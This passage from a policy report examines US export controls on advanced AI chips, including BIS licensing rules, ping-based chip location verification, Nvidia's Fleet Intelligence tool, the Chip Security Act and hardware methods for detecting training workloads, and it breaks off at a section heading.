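BIS published the rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump took office. It gave companies until 15 May to comply, and until January 2026 to meet the most demanding security conditions. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials in May 2025 not to enforce the rule, and BIS announced that it would rescind it. BIS formally did so eighteen months later. The rescission removed the country tiers, the control on weights, the low-volume exception and the validated end-user programme for data centres, as the National Law Review (2026) reports, though the older general programme survives. No one therefore knows from experience whether companies would have filed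 accurate chip accounts, or whether BIS could have checked them.

### The remote-access rule

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Its main provision applies to data centres in any foreign country, including the closest allies. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The threshold is less than half the old low-volume limit, but BIS now counts only the computing power that restricted companies receive. Exports to an operator that has 100,000 chips but no such customers don't need a licence under this provision.

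BIS adds up the access a restricted company gets across "linked data centres". Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes these as sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator in Finland rents a Chinese company's subsidiary 500 H100s at one site and 400 at another. Neither site reaches the threshold, but if the two work as one system, the total is about 14 million TPP and the exporter needs a licence. The rule also covers indirect use, such as when a Singaporean start-up rents the chips and trains a model for a company in Beijing.

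If a data centre won't or can't provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless the exporter can resolve the doubt. An exporter also can't protect itself by not asking for that information.

The duty also continues after delivery, because BIS treats a change of use as a new transfer. A data centre that starts serving restricted companies above the threshold needs a licence even if it bought its chips years ago for another purpose. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that suppliers must warn their customers of this when they ship chips without a licence. Operators that were already serving such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. WilmerHale complains that BIS has not said which existing prohibition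 these licences would lift, and doubts whether BIS had the authority to issue every part of the rule.

One notable exception covers "commercial recommender systems", which only rank, filter or suggest products and content, such as the software that picks the next video on a social media app. A data centre can supply any amount of compute for these systems if BIS receives a report of the arrangement. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. Applying the exception requires someone to establish what the customer's software does, and a cloud provider would find that as hard to check in Virginia as in Finland.

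A separate provision works by country, as the Diffusion Rule did. It requires a licence for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, and BIS can add other countries to the list. American-owned recipients are exempt, though their suppliers must file monthly reports, each due by the first business day of the following month. The exemption doesn't extend to the main provision, so an American company's data centre in Malaysia still needs a licence to rent large amounts of compute to a Chinese customer.

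With the Diffusion Rule gone, BIS can no longer expect regular chip counts from American sites. The new rule does not replace them, since it covers only hardware that goes to or moves within a foreign country. It does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia.

### A domestic cluster licence

Validated end-user status was in effect a licence to hold a large cluster, provided the holder kept it secure, reported on it and let officials inspect it. Most of the conditions have little to do with geography, and the security conditions could apply to an American site almost word for word. Data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the standard for the federal government's most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. BIS prohibited windows in the core server areas and required either round-the-clock guard patrols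 or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Companies had to keep the weights of controlled models on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave through any interface. If someone could extract the weights through an interface within six months, the company had to restrict that interface to a narrow, closely reviewed channel. Companies also had to screen staff who had unescorted access and run a programme to detect insiders who might steal or misuse the systems.

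The reporting conditions would transfer as well. A holder had to keep records for five years, let BIS inspect its records and buildings, and tell BIS if it failed to meet any requirement. It had to report stolen or missing shipments within 30 days. The 180-day notice of a new site might be the most useful condition for a domestic overseer, who would learn of a frontier-scale data centre about six months before the chips arrived.

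Under the BIS rules, the owner of the chips applied for the licence, and any other company operating them needed its own authorisation. That would suit the American market, where the chip owner, the building owner and the model developer may be three different companies. A domestic version would still have to adopt the national programme's customer list, because otherwise the file would not name the developer.

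Other conditions make sense only abroad, including the country quotas, percentage limits, assurances from foreign governments and proof that chips have not crossed a border. The checks for Chinese ownership and Chinese equipment could apply at home, but few of the companies that matter would fail them.

The condition on training is harder to classify. A validated end user needed permission from BIS to train a model above the weights threshold only if the training took place outside the United States and the partner countries. If Congress removed that geographical limit, the condition would require a licence for each frontier training run, a far greater power than licensing the ownership of chips. BIS also wrote that running finished models for foreign customers would be prohibited only if "equivalent restrictions" applied to computing resources in the United States, so its drafters had at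 least considered domestic limits.

None of the conditions concerns the model's behaviour. A company could have met them all without testing a model for dangerous abilities, writing a safety plan or reporting that a model had escaped its operators' control. Of the six questions an overseer has to answer, a cluster licence on this pattern would cover who holds the compute and where it is. A customer list would also show who uses the compute, and the security audits would cover theft, which is part of the question about safeguards. Congress or an agency would have to write the conditions on testing and safety from scratch.

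The remote-access rule suggests a different kind of licence, based on use. A company could hold any number of chips for running finished models but would need permission before it used more than a set amount for training. Chip suppliers would have to ask data centres who their customers were and refuse to supply any that wouldn't answer. The rule on linked sites would stop a developer from staying under the threshold by spreading a run over several buildings that work as one, but not from dividing separate pieces of work among unrelated providers. Such a licence would affect far fewer companies than a licence to hold chips, but it would be much harder to enforce, because a cluster can switch from running a chatbot to training a new one without anyone outside noticing, unless the hardware itself can report or prevent the change.

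Either licence would need a threshold, and BIS's figures are a rough guide. In the countries it trusted most, BIS asked to see a buyer's certificate only once the total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. A cluster of that size needs about six months to reach 10^26 operations, so a domestic threshold at that level would exclude most universities and start-ups but still cover a developer well before it reached the 2023 order's threshold of 100,000 chips.

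The incentive would be harder to reproduce than any of the conditions. Companies had reason to seek validated status because the alternative was to apply for licences one at a time and compete for a country's quota. An American company that buys chips for a site in Texas needs no permission now, so it would gain nothing by accepting audits and guards. BIS's main penalty, revoking validated status, also works only against a company that needs it to get more chips. To create the same incentive at home, Congress would first have to make it illegal to hold a large cluster without a licence.

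## Verifying where chips are

A licence or a customer list records where a company says its chips are. Officials can check by visiting the building or by timing how long the chips take to respond to a signal. BIS suggested that national validated end users could use timed signals to prove their chips had stayed in the approved country. Nvidia has now told some foreign customers to run software that uses these signals, and Congress may soon require some form of diversion check on every advanced data-centre chip sent abroad.

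### How a timed signal limits a chip's distance

Delay-based verification, also called ping-based verification, needs a trusted "landmark" server at a known place and a chip with a secret cryptographic key built in. Recent AI chips already have such keys, which let a customer confirm that a chip is genuine. A check has four steps:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
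2. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows which chip replied.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The conversion is a single formula, in which *d* is the distance, *v* the speed of the signal and *t* the round-trip time:

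*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 km a second. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the request is sent, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.01 / 2 = 1,000 km away. It is usually much closer, because cables don't run straight and the chip needs time to sign its reply. A careful official might still use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km a second, in case someone has set up a faster radio link.

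| Round-trip time | Greatest distance through fibre | Greatest distance at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 milliseconds | 30 km | 45 km |
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | 150 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

Suppose an exporter sells chips to a data centre near Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply from one of them in 10 milliseconds. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore and the Chinese mainland is farther, so the chip cannot be in either, even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. With several landmark servers, officials can draw a circle around each and conclude that the chip is where they all overlap.

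A fast reply proves that the chip is near the server, because no signal can travel faster than light. A slow reply could come from a distant chip, a congested network or an operator who is deliberately delaying it, so officials can't conclude from it that the chip is in China.

The same limit matters for domestic oversight. If a developer declared 50,000 chips in Texas, officials could use the method to confirm that those chips were in or near Texas, but not that the developer had no others, because only declared chips are sent a signal.

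### Accuracy, cost and weak points

The idea draws heavily on *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The report compared several methods and found delay-based ones the most promising. GPS is a poor alternative because its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Researchers have since demonstrated delay checks on Nvidia's H100, using ordinary servers rented from Google's cloud as landmarks.

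Every unexplained millisecond of delay adds 100 km to the possible range, which matters a lot over short distances. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to a Tech Times article relayed by Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell one building from another in northern Virginia, where dozens of data centres are within 20 miles of each other. An inspector there would still need an address from the owner.

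The cost is low by the industry's standards. Transformer reports that IAPS researchers estimated that updating the chips' firmware, or built-in software, might cost less than $1 million and take as little as six months. They thought a worldwide network would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* also puts the number needed for good global accuracy below 500. A network for the United States alone would be smaller, and the Google demonstration suggests that it might not need dedicated servers.

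Security is the harder problem. The scheme assumes that only the chip can produce its signature, but Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. Another device near the landmark server could then use the key to answer for a chip that had been moved elsewhere. They propose recognising each chip by its hardware characteristics instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

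Even a perfect check would leave out who is using the chip, which is the whole point of the remote-access rule.

Delay checks can still be useful despite these problems, because a smuggler has to fool the check for every chip in a shipment and keep fooling it. A later IAPS report, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, argues that a check can be valuable even if it only makes evasion more expensive. The report also compares delay checks with visits and video tours. Visits work well but need a lot of staff, so IAPS would save them for high-risk exports. Video tours are cheaper but easier to fake, perhaps with AI-generated footage.

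That ranking looks different inside the United States. BIS needs remote checks because smuggled chips can be almost anywhere and its officers can't easily visit a warehouse in Johor. Frontier training takes place at a small number of very large American sites, which inspectors can visit in person. A timed signal would mainly be useful between visits, to show that the chips they counted were still there.

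### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has built a commercial tool for estimating where chips are, Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025 and made generally available in May 2026. When Nvidia was still demonstrating the feature privately, an official described it to reporters as optional software that used delays in communication with Nvidia's servers to estimate a chip's location (TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*).

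The operator of a data centre installs a small open-source program, called an agent, on its servers. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the agent collects read-only measurements of the equipment, called telemetry, and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia estimates location from this telemetry and from signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The tool works with the Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of chips. Only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips get the cryptographic attestation that proves a chip's identity, so the evidence about the older Hopper chips is weaker.

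On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that neoclouds will use the tool to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free.

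Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips it sells for AI). That is about as many as in a single frontier training cluster, and no outsider has checked the figure. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers, what happens to a company that refuses, or whether BIS will see the data outside an audit.

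A domestic overseer may be most interested in the inventory. An operator that runs the agent on every server produces a continuously updated list of its chips, which is most of what a registry would need. But the requirement doesn't apply to American companies, and a tool from Nvidia can't count the chips Google designs for itself. Nvidia could make the software a condition of sale in the United States without waiting for Congress, but it has little commercial reason to, because its largest American customers would dislike the condition and some of them make competing chips.

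### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal duty rather than a condition set by sellers. In June, Michigan congressman Huizenga (2026) offered a detailed version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, as an addition to the House's annual defence bill. It covers advanced AI chips already under export controls, and computers containing them, if they are designed or marketed for data centres. Ordinary central processors and network switches are exempt.

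The Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for any covered product exported to a foreign country, re-exported from one to another or transferred within one. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the product to China or another destination of concern. Despite the name, it need not be part of the chip. The text accepts:

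- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, made by a company with American headquarters, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable;
- ping-based location checks through a trusted landmark server;
- any other method, or combination of methods, that Commerce finds can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

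A company that relies on its own statement of where its chips are must also certify that it has continuous and secure control of them, including their repair and disposal. Commerce could require different methods for different regions and companies. For example, a Malaysian start-up's chips might have to respond to signals that check their location, while a nearby Microsoft data centre might only have to submit a signed inventory.

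The duty to report is weaker than it used to be. House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft from July of that year, would have required anyone licensed or otherwise authorised to export a covered chip to promptly tell BIS about credible information that the chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. Under Huizenga's text, the final rule "may include" a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. The grace period makes sense because some failures will be innocent, but Commerce could decide not to require reports at all.

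Huizenga's text also leaves out a study that matters for oversight. The marked-up draft shows that an earlier wording required Commerce to study "workload verification methods", which would check what a chip is computing. Commerce could still examine any other method it thought appropriate for preventing unauthorised use.

Commerce would first assess the available methods and their costs. If the President signed the June text at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress by late July 2027, propose rules by late September and finish them by the end of the year. It would then review possible improvements every year for several years. It could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and Commerce's other export-control powers were not enough to deal with competition from foreign chips.

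The bill has met little resistance in Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). By July, Senate leaders were expected to include it in their own defence bill (Senator Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a further push for chip controls last month, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company already accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

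On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Act to the final defence package. He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. The journalist Maggie Eastland reported this the next day, citing unnamed people who said the bill had changed little. The negotiators had not yet released the final text, so the details in Huizenga's version may differ from what becomes law. Both chambers still have to pass the package, as they have every year for half a century.

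### Objections and replies

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, which represent chipmakers and technology companies, joined other industry groups in asking the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the Act's "burdensome" tracking requirements. They wanted a full review of feasibility and technical standards before Congress legislated, and warned that the Act might cost too much and still fail to achieve its goals.

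Supporters replied that the necessary parts were already in the chips. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Act, pointed out that Nvidia markets attestation as a way to protect customers' data, and that a software update could extend it to verifying a chip's location. James Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, told AI Frontiers that he didn't think the update would take Nvidia much work.

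Nvidia has since settled much of this argument by releasing a tool and requiring customers to use it. The industry also got part of what it asked for, since Huizenga's text puts an assessment before the rules, although the assessment would come after Congress had legislated. The tool is weaker evidence that the checks can withstand someone determined to cheat, because its users so far have mostly been customers who chose to install it.

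A more serious difficulty is security. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, objects that an earlier draft didn't say how anyone would verify a chip's location if an attacker had broken into its protected computing area, or what would happen to users who faked their signals. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but defends them as a cheap deterrent for large projects, where a smuggler would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips.

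I find that answer convincing for large clusters, which are the ones that matter for frontier training, but less convincing for a smuggler who sells chips a few at a time. Huizenga's text addresses the critics' objections mainly by directing Commerce to study tampering and estimate what it would cost to defeat each method at scale.

Location verification could also weaken foreign buyers' trust in American chips. Chinese regulators have questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as back doors, and Nvidia has replied that its chips have no back doors or "kill switches" that could disable them remotely. Delay checks don't require either one, and Huizenga's text states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch or any feature that hinders a chip's operation. Foreign buyers may still worry about what a later update could do. CSIS warns that badly designed rules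 could erode the trust behind America's dominance in chips, and Transformer notes that some buyers might turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei.

Location verification would be less likely to drive customers away in the United States than abroad, because an American frontier developer is unlikely to switch to Huawei. Confidentiality would be a bigger concern, because a daily list of a developer's chips and sites would show how fast it was expanding and perhaps when it was preparing for a large training run. Developers would want to know who could see that list, particularly if it passed through Nvidia, which also sells to their competitors.

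### Whether chips sold at home would carry the same features

Nvidia sells the same chip designs in Texas and Malaysia, so most new American clusters probably have the keys and firmware needed for a location check. Fleet Intelligence is generally available, so an American operator could presumably install it today. But operators have no duty to turn it on and report the results.

The Act would not create that duty. It applies when a chip goes abroad, and the June text says that nothing in it directs Commerce to apply the requirements to chips in the United States. This does not strictly forbid Commerce from doing so, but its power to demand information from companies covers only exports, re-exports and foreign transfers. Its power to keep a record of covered chips, with the location and current user of each, has no such limit in its wording. An official might read that as permission to list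 chips in the United States, but the Act would give no matching power to make their owners provide the information. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, described its purpose as tagging "any chip that leaves the United States".

The largest American companies might not become used to location signals through their foreign sites either, because they are the most likely to qualify for signed statements instead. A statement about a data centre in Johor produces no equipment or software that carries over to one in Virginia, though the habit of keeping an auditable inventory might.

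### The smuggling argument for a domestic registry

Smuggling could justify registering chips domestically as part of export control. When someone buys a server from a reseller in Texas for use in Texas, BIS receives no application because nothing is exported. If the buyer later ships the server to China with false papers, its chips will never have been enrolled in any location check, because the Act's duty begins at export and a smuggler will not comply. A register starting at the first sale would at least link each chip's serial number to a buyer, whom investigators could ask where the chip went.

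On 1 October 2026, American authorities arrested a man they accuse of sending GPU servers worth more than $300 million to China, using paperwork for shipments to Malaysia and Singapore (El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026)). In New York, a broker pleaded guilty in a case about the diversion of $2.5 billion in Nvidia servers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026).

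These cases support a domestic register more strongly if the smugglers first bought the chips in the United States. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, told Transformer that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor that imports chips legally into Malaysia or another third country, relabels them and ships them on to China. The Act's foreign checks target this route. A domestic register would help with chips that smugglers buy inside the United States and export under a false description. Smugglers might use that route more if checks abroad improved, but it is a narrower reason for registering every American cluster.

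Nvidia disputes the scale of chip smuggling. It told the news site Tom's Hardware that the diversion in recent court cases amounted to "less than one half of one percent", and called smuggling a "nonfactor". Court cases cover only smugglers who are caught, and Nvidia has an interest in a low figure. But if the true share is anywhere near that small, a register of all domestic chips would burden many honest owners to find a few smugglers. A threshold of several thousand chips would spare most of those owners but miss small purchases that a smuggler could combine. That gap could be acceptable in a register meant only for safety.

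### What a registry would add to what is already known

The largest American data centres are hard to hide. They need land, building permits, substations and power contracts, and their owners often announce them. An outsider can estimate the number of chips from a site's electricity supply. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, so 100,000 of them need roughly 140 megawatts. A government that only wanted a list of the biggest sites could compile one without tracking chips.

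Power use reveals less about smaller sites. A cluster of 16,000 H100s, enough to reach 10^26 operations in about six months, needs about 22 megawatts, and many data centres unrelated to AI draw as much. A registry could distinguish the two. It would also show which generation of chips a site had, who owned them and when they changed hands, which satellite images and electricity bills do not show.

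IAPS favours combining location checks with a central registry. The two work well together because the registry lists the chips to test, and the tests show whether the list is accurate. Officials could test a random sample instead of every chip. Suppose a developer registers 100,000 chips at one site and secretly moves 1,000 of them to another state. If officials test 500 registered chips at random, the chance of picking at least one that has moved is over 99%. If only 100 have moved, the chance falls to about 39%, but 100 chips hardly matter for frontier training. Broken and disconnected chips would also fail the test, so officials would have to check repair records or send an inspector before accusing anyone.

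Malaysia's reported plan to make data centres disclose the GPUs they import is a simpler model. Malaysia relies on imported AI chips, so the disclosures could give a nearly complete national count. The United States also imports many of its chips, since a Taiwanese company makes most of Nvidia's, but the importer may be a server maker or distributor that resells them. An American version would work better if data centres had to disclose chips once they received them. It would then cover Google and xAI, which identity checks on cloud customers miss, and officials could compare each disclosure with the chipmaker's sales records.

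A disclosure duty of this kind would need no new hardware and no signals from the chips, and for domestic purposes it would provide most of the value of a registry. It would show who holds large amounts of compute and where. If data centres also had to name their main tenants, it would usually show which developer was using the chips. A developer could still comply fully and start a dangerous training run on chips whose locations were correctly registered.

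## From a chip's location to what it is doing

An overseer who knows where a developer's chips are could find out what the chips are doing by inspecting records of past training, measuring the chips' electricity use, or requiring authorization before the chips can run. Researchers have developed these ideas mostly for international agreements, in which governments don't trust one another's reports. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that registries and location checks are insufficient unless the regulator also understands what the chips are doing. This year, they and others used real hardware to test ways of recognising training, but the more ambitious proposals are still designs.

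### Training logs that inspectors can check

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system for checking whether a company had broken rules on training. (Chinchilla was a large language model.) He had both domestic oversight and treaties in mind. The system would work in four steps:

1. At random moments, firmware briefly pauses a chip and copies the part of the model in its memory. The developer keeps the copy. The firmware computes a short fingerprint of it, called a hash, and stores this where the developer can't change it.
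2. The developer keeps a "training transcript" of every run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a registry, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the fingerprints.
4. The developer matches each fingerprint to a transcript. The two sides then verify, without exposing the developer's secrets, that the training in the transcript would have produced the saved part of the model.

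Officials would learn much more from a verified transcript of a training run than from any export-control record. They could establish how much compute the run used, whether the training data included code for cyberattacks, and how well the finished model performed on tests of dangerous abilities.

Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip, because a large run leaves traces on many of them. If they inspect once a month and the run lasts a month, Shavit's formula for the number of chips to inspect, *s*, reduces to:

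*s* ≥ ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*)

Here *p* is the inspectors' target probability of catching the run, and *q* is the probability that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of it. *q* equals the share of the developer's chips that took part in the run multiplied by the chance that a participating chip saved at least one fingerprint.

Suppose a developer with 100,000 H100s passes a legal limit on training and spends another 10^26 operations over the next 30 days. At full speed, that takes about 39% of its chips. If each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, about 95% of the chips used will have at least one by the end of the month, so *q* is about 0.37. Inspectors then need to check only six chips for a 90% chance of catching the run. If the chips ran below full speed, the developer would have to use more of them, which would make the run easier to catch.

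Shavit also estimated that governments would need roughly 232 inspectors for a worldwide system. The estimate is for catching training runs of about 10^25 operations among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

The inspections are the easy part of Shavit's proposal. Repeating a whole training run to check a transcript would take as much computing as the original, and the result wouldn't match exactly because of small differences between machines. The firmware would have to identify which part of a chip's memory held the model. Many chips sold before 2023 lacked the necessary security features. Shavit also knew of no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network or doing other work, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. He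 called his proposal a high-level design and listed these as problems for others to solve.

A domestic regulator could start with a simpler system than Shavit's, which needs fingerprints and tamper checks because it is meant to withstand hackers working for a hostile government. Congress could require developers to keep training transcripts and let auditors read them, with penalties for false records, much as it does for financial records. This would need no new hardware. It would give weaker protection against a company that is prepared to lie, although falsifying the record of a frontier run would require many employees to stay silent.

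The Asterisk essay combined Shavit's fingerprints with its plan for registering training runs in advance, so that the chips would later provide evidence of whether a developer had trained what it declared. The essay acknowledged that the fingerprints might be unwieldy because of their cost and the risk of leaking trade secrets.

### Recognising training from power and telemetry

A chip's physical behaviour can also indicate what it is doing. A model answers a user by passing data forward through its layers. Training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, and then an update to the numbers in the model. These steps change how much power the chip draws and how it uses its memory.

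Rahman and Tajdari tried to detect training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature, memory use and the amount of data moving between the chip and its host computer. They sampled each reading once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, some with up to eight chips together. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, without access to the model, its data or its code. It misclassified about 3% of the non-training runs as training.

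These readings cost almost nothing to collect, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already gathers telemetry from data centres. A cloud provider could use the method on its customers, since they don't control the underlying machines. A government could not rely on it to check a company that owns its chips, because that company controls the software that reports the readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a future hardware feature would stop the owner from altering the readings.

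An outside sensor avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200, a newer relative of the H100. They recorded 930 five-second samples while the chip ran seventeen AI models and twenty-five kinds of non-AI work. Their software separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The update at the end of each training step was especially easy to recognise. But officials would need physical access to the chips and probably a continuous presence at the site.

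*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses a similar signal, the current supplied to the chip, to check whether the chip is doing the work its operator declared. The verifier records the current during the declared work, and the monitor raises an alarm when the current no longer matches that record. In a test on one H200, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, typically three seconds after they began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

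This suits domestic oversight better than a general training detector because it checks a company's own statement, but it is far from working at a frontier site. Kimpson used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), which is tiny by current standards. If 100,000 chips each had a monitor with the same alarm rate, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so they would have to monitor a sample of the chips or combine signals from many.

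The recordings of permitted work must also be complete and truthful. When Kimpson left out recordings of the idle chip, the monitor sounded an alarm almost the whole time the chip was idle. That mistake is obvious, but other faults in the recordings made the monitor miss training without raising any alarm. Inspectors can guard against some of these failures by running a known training job and checking that the monitor detects it.

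A single power meter for a whole building would be simpler to install. During a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that follows this rhythm as it drifts. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the software detected at least 96% of training runs whose operators were not trying to hide them. The false-alarm rate was 1% for each five-minute observation, which would mean about three false alarms a day at a site that only ran finished models. Officials could reduce false alarms by looking for a pattern that lasted all day.

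That evidence comes from simulated power data, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that other equipment with a similar cycle could also set off the detector. In several of these studies, deliberately disguising the workload lowered detection, but usually slowed the work or required extra compute.

Detecting that a site was training a model might be enough to prove a violation of an agreement that banned large training runs. It would be much less informative in the United States, where training is legal and frontier developers do it all the time. Officials would already expect a meter in Memphis to detect training at xAI. Domestically, the meter would be most useful for checking statements about particular sites, such as a claim that a data centre only serves users or that a training run ended in March. Officials could also multiply the number of chips by the hours of training to estimate the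 compute used, and compare this with the developer's report.

### Chips that need a licence to run

An operating licence would be a signed digital file that the chip checks, unlike the cluster licence discussed earlier, which is a legal permission for a company to hold chips. In the version researchers call offline licensing, the file permits a set amount of computing or period of use. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops until its owner installs a new licence. The chip needn't be connected to the internet between installations.

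If licences counted operations, they would give a regulator the running total that a chip registry lacks. An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed performs about 10^21 operations a month. A regulator that issued a company 100,000 licences, each for that many operations, would know that the company could perform up to 10^26 operations before renewing them. Like a cloud provider's bill, the licences would not show whether those operations went into a single model.

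Unlike a meter or a log, an operating licence could also let the regulator enforce a decision. If a developer ignored an order to stop, the regulator could refuse to renew its licences. This also makes mistakes more harmful. A failure in the renewal system could shut down a working data centre, and an attacker who stole the key used to sign licences could issue them to anyone.

According to Shavit, Nvidia has done something similar before, using firmware to limit how well its GPUs could mine cryptocurrency. Doing this securely on AI chips is harder, because the owner may spend a great deal to defeat the limit. In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress lists offline licensing among possible conditions for exporting chips and says that some such mechanisms may require years of research. Burga proposed letting less trusted buyers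 receive up to 1,700 H100s a year without an export licence if the chips had approved security features, but only 200 if they didn't. BIS has since removed the low-volume exception this depended on. The proposal also relied on rewarding chipmakers with easier access to foreign markets, which doesn't apply to sales within the United States.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, plans to propose a bill next year on operating licences for advanced processors. Infobae reports that the bill would require each processor to have a licence and verify it before connecting. The Chip Security Act, by contrast, would help officials find a diverted chip but would not let them disable it. According to CSIS, an earlier draft of the Act left performance limits and telemetry for a feasibility study and later review.

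It is unclear whether Foster's plan would cover chips in the United States. He has yet to introduce a bill, and neither Infobae's account of his interview with MIT Technology Review nor Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) mentions domestic chips. A licence to "operate" a chip could apply anywhere. But his stated concern is smuggling, and Reuters reported in 2025 that his earlier plan was to stop chips from starting up if they weren't properly licensed under export controls. If the new bill follows that model, an American company would need no operating licence for a chip it buys and uses in Texas.

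That exemption would be awkward to enforce, because a smuggler could buy unlocked chips in Texas and ship them to China, where they would work normally. To prevent this, manufacturers would have to lock every advanced chip before its first sale, and law-abiding American owners would need licences too. The government could issue those automatically, with no conditions on how owners used the chips. But it would still have built a system for licensing domestic chip use in order to enforce export controls, and a later Congress would only have to add the conditions.

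Foster says Nvidia representatives told him privately they could implement the safeguards in the Chip Security Act. He says they never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it. His account concerns location checks, and a chip that can report its location doesn't necessarily have a secure way to count its operations or stop itself from running.

Nvidia has strongly opposed hidden controls, arguing last year that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Taipei Times, 2025). That objection doesn't fully apply to a licence written into law, because the licence would not be secret. Nvidia's underlying worry about security still applies, since any means of disabling a chip remotely is a target for attackers.

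### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

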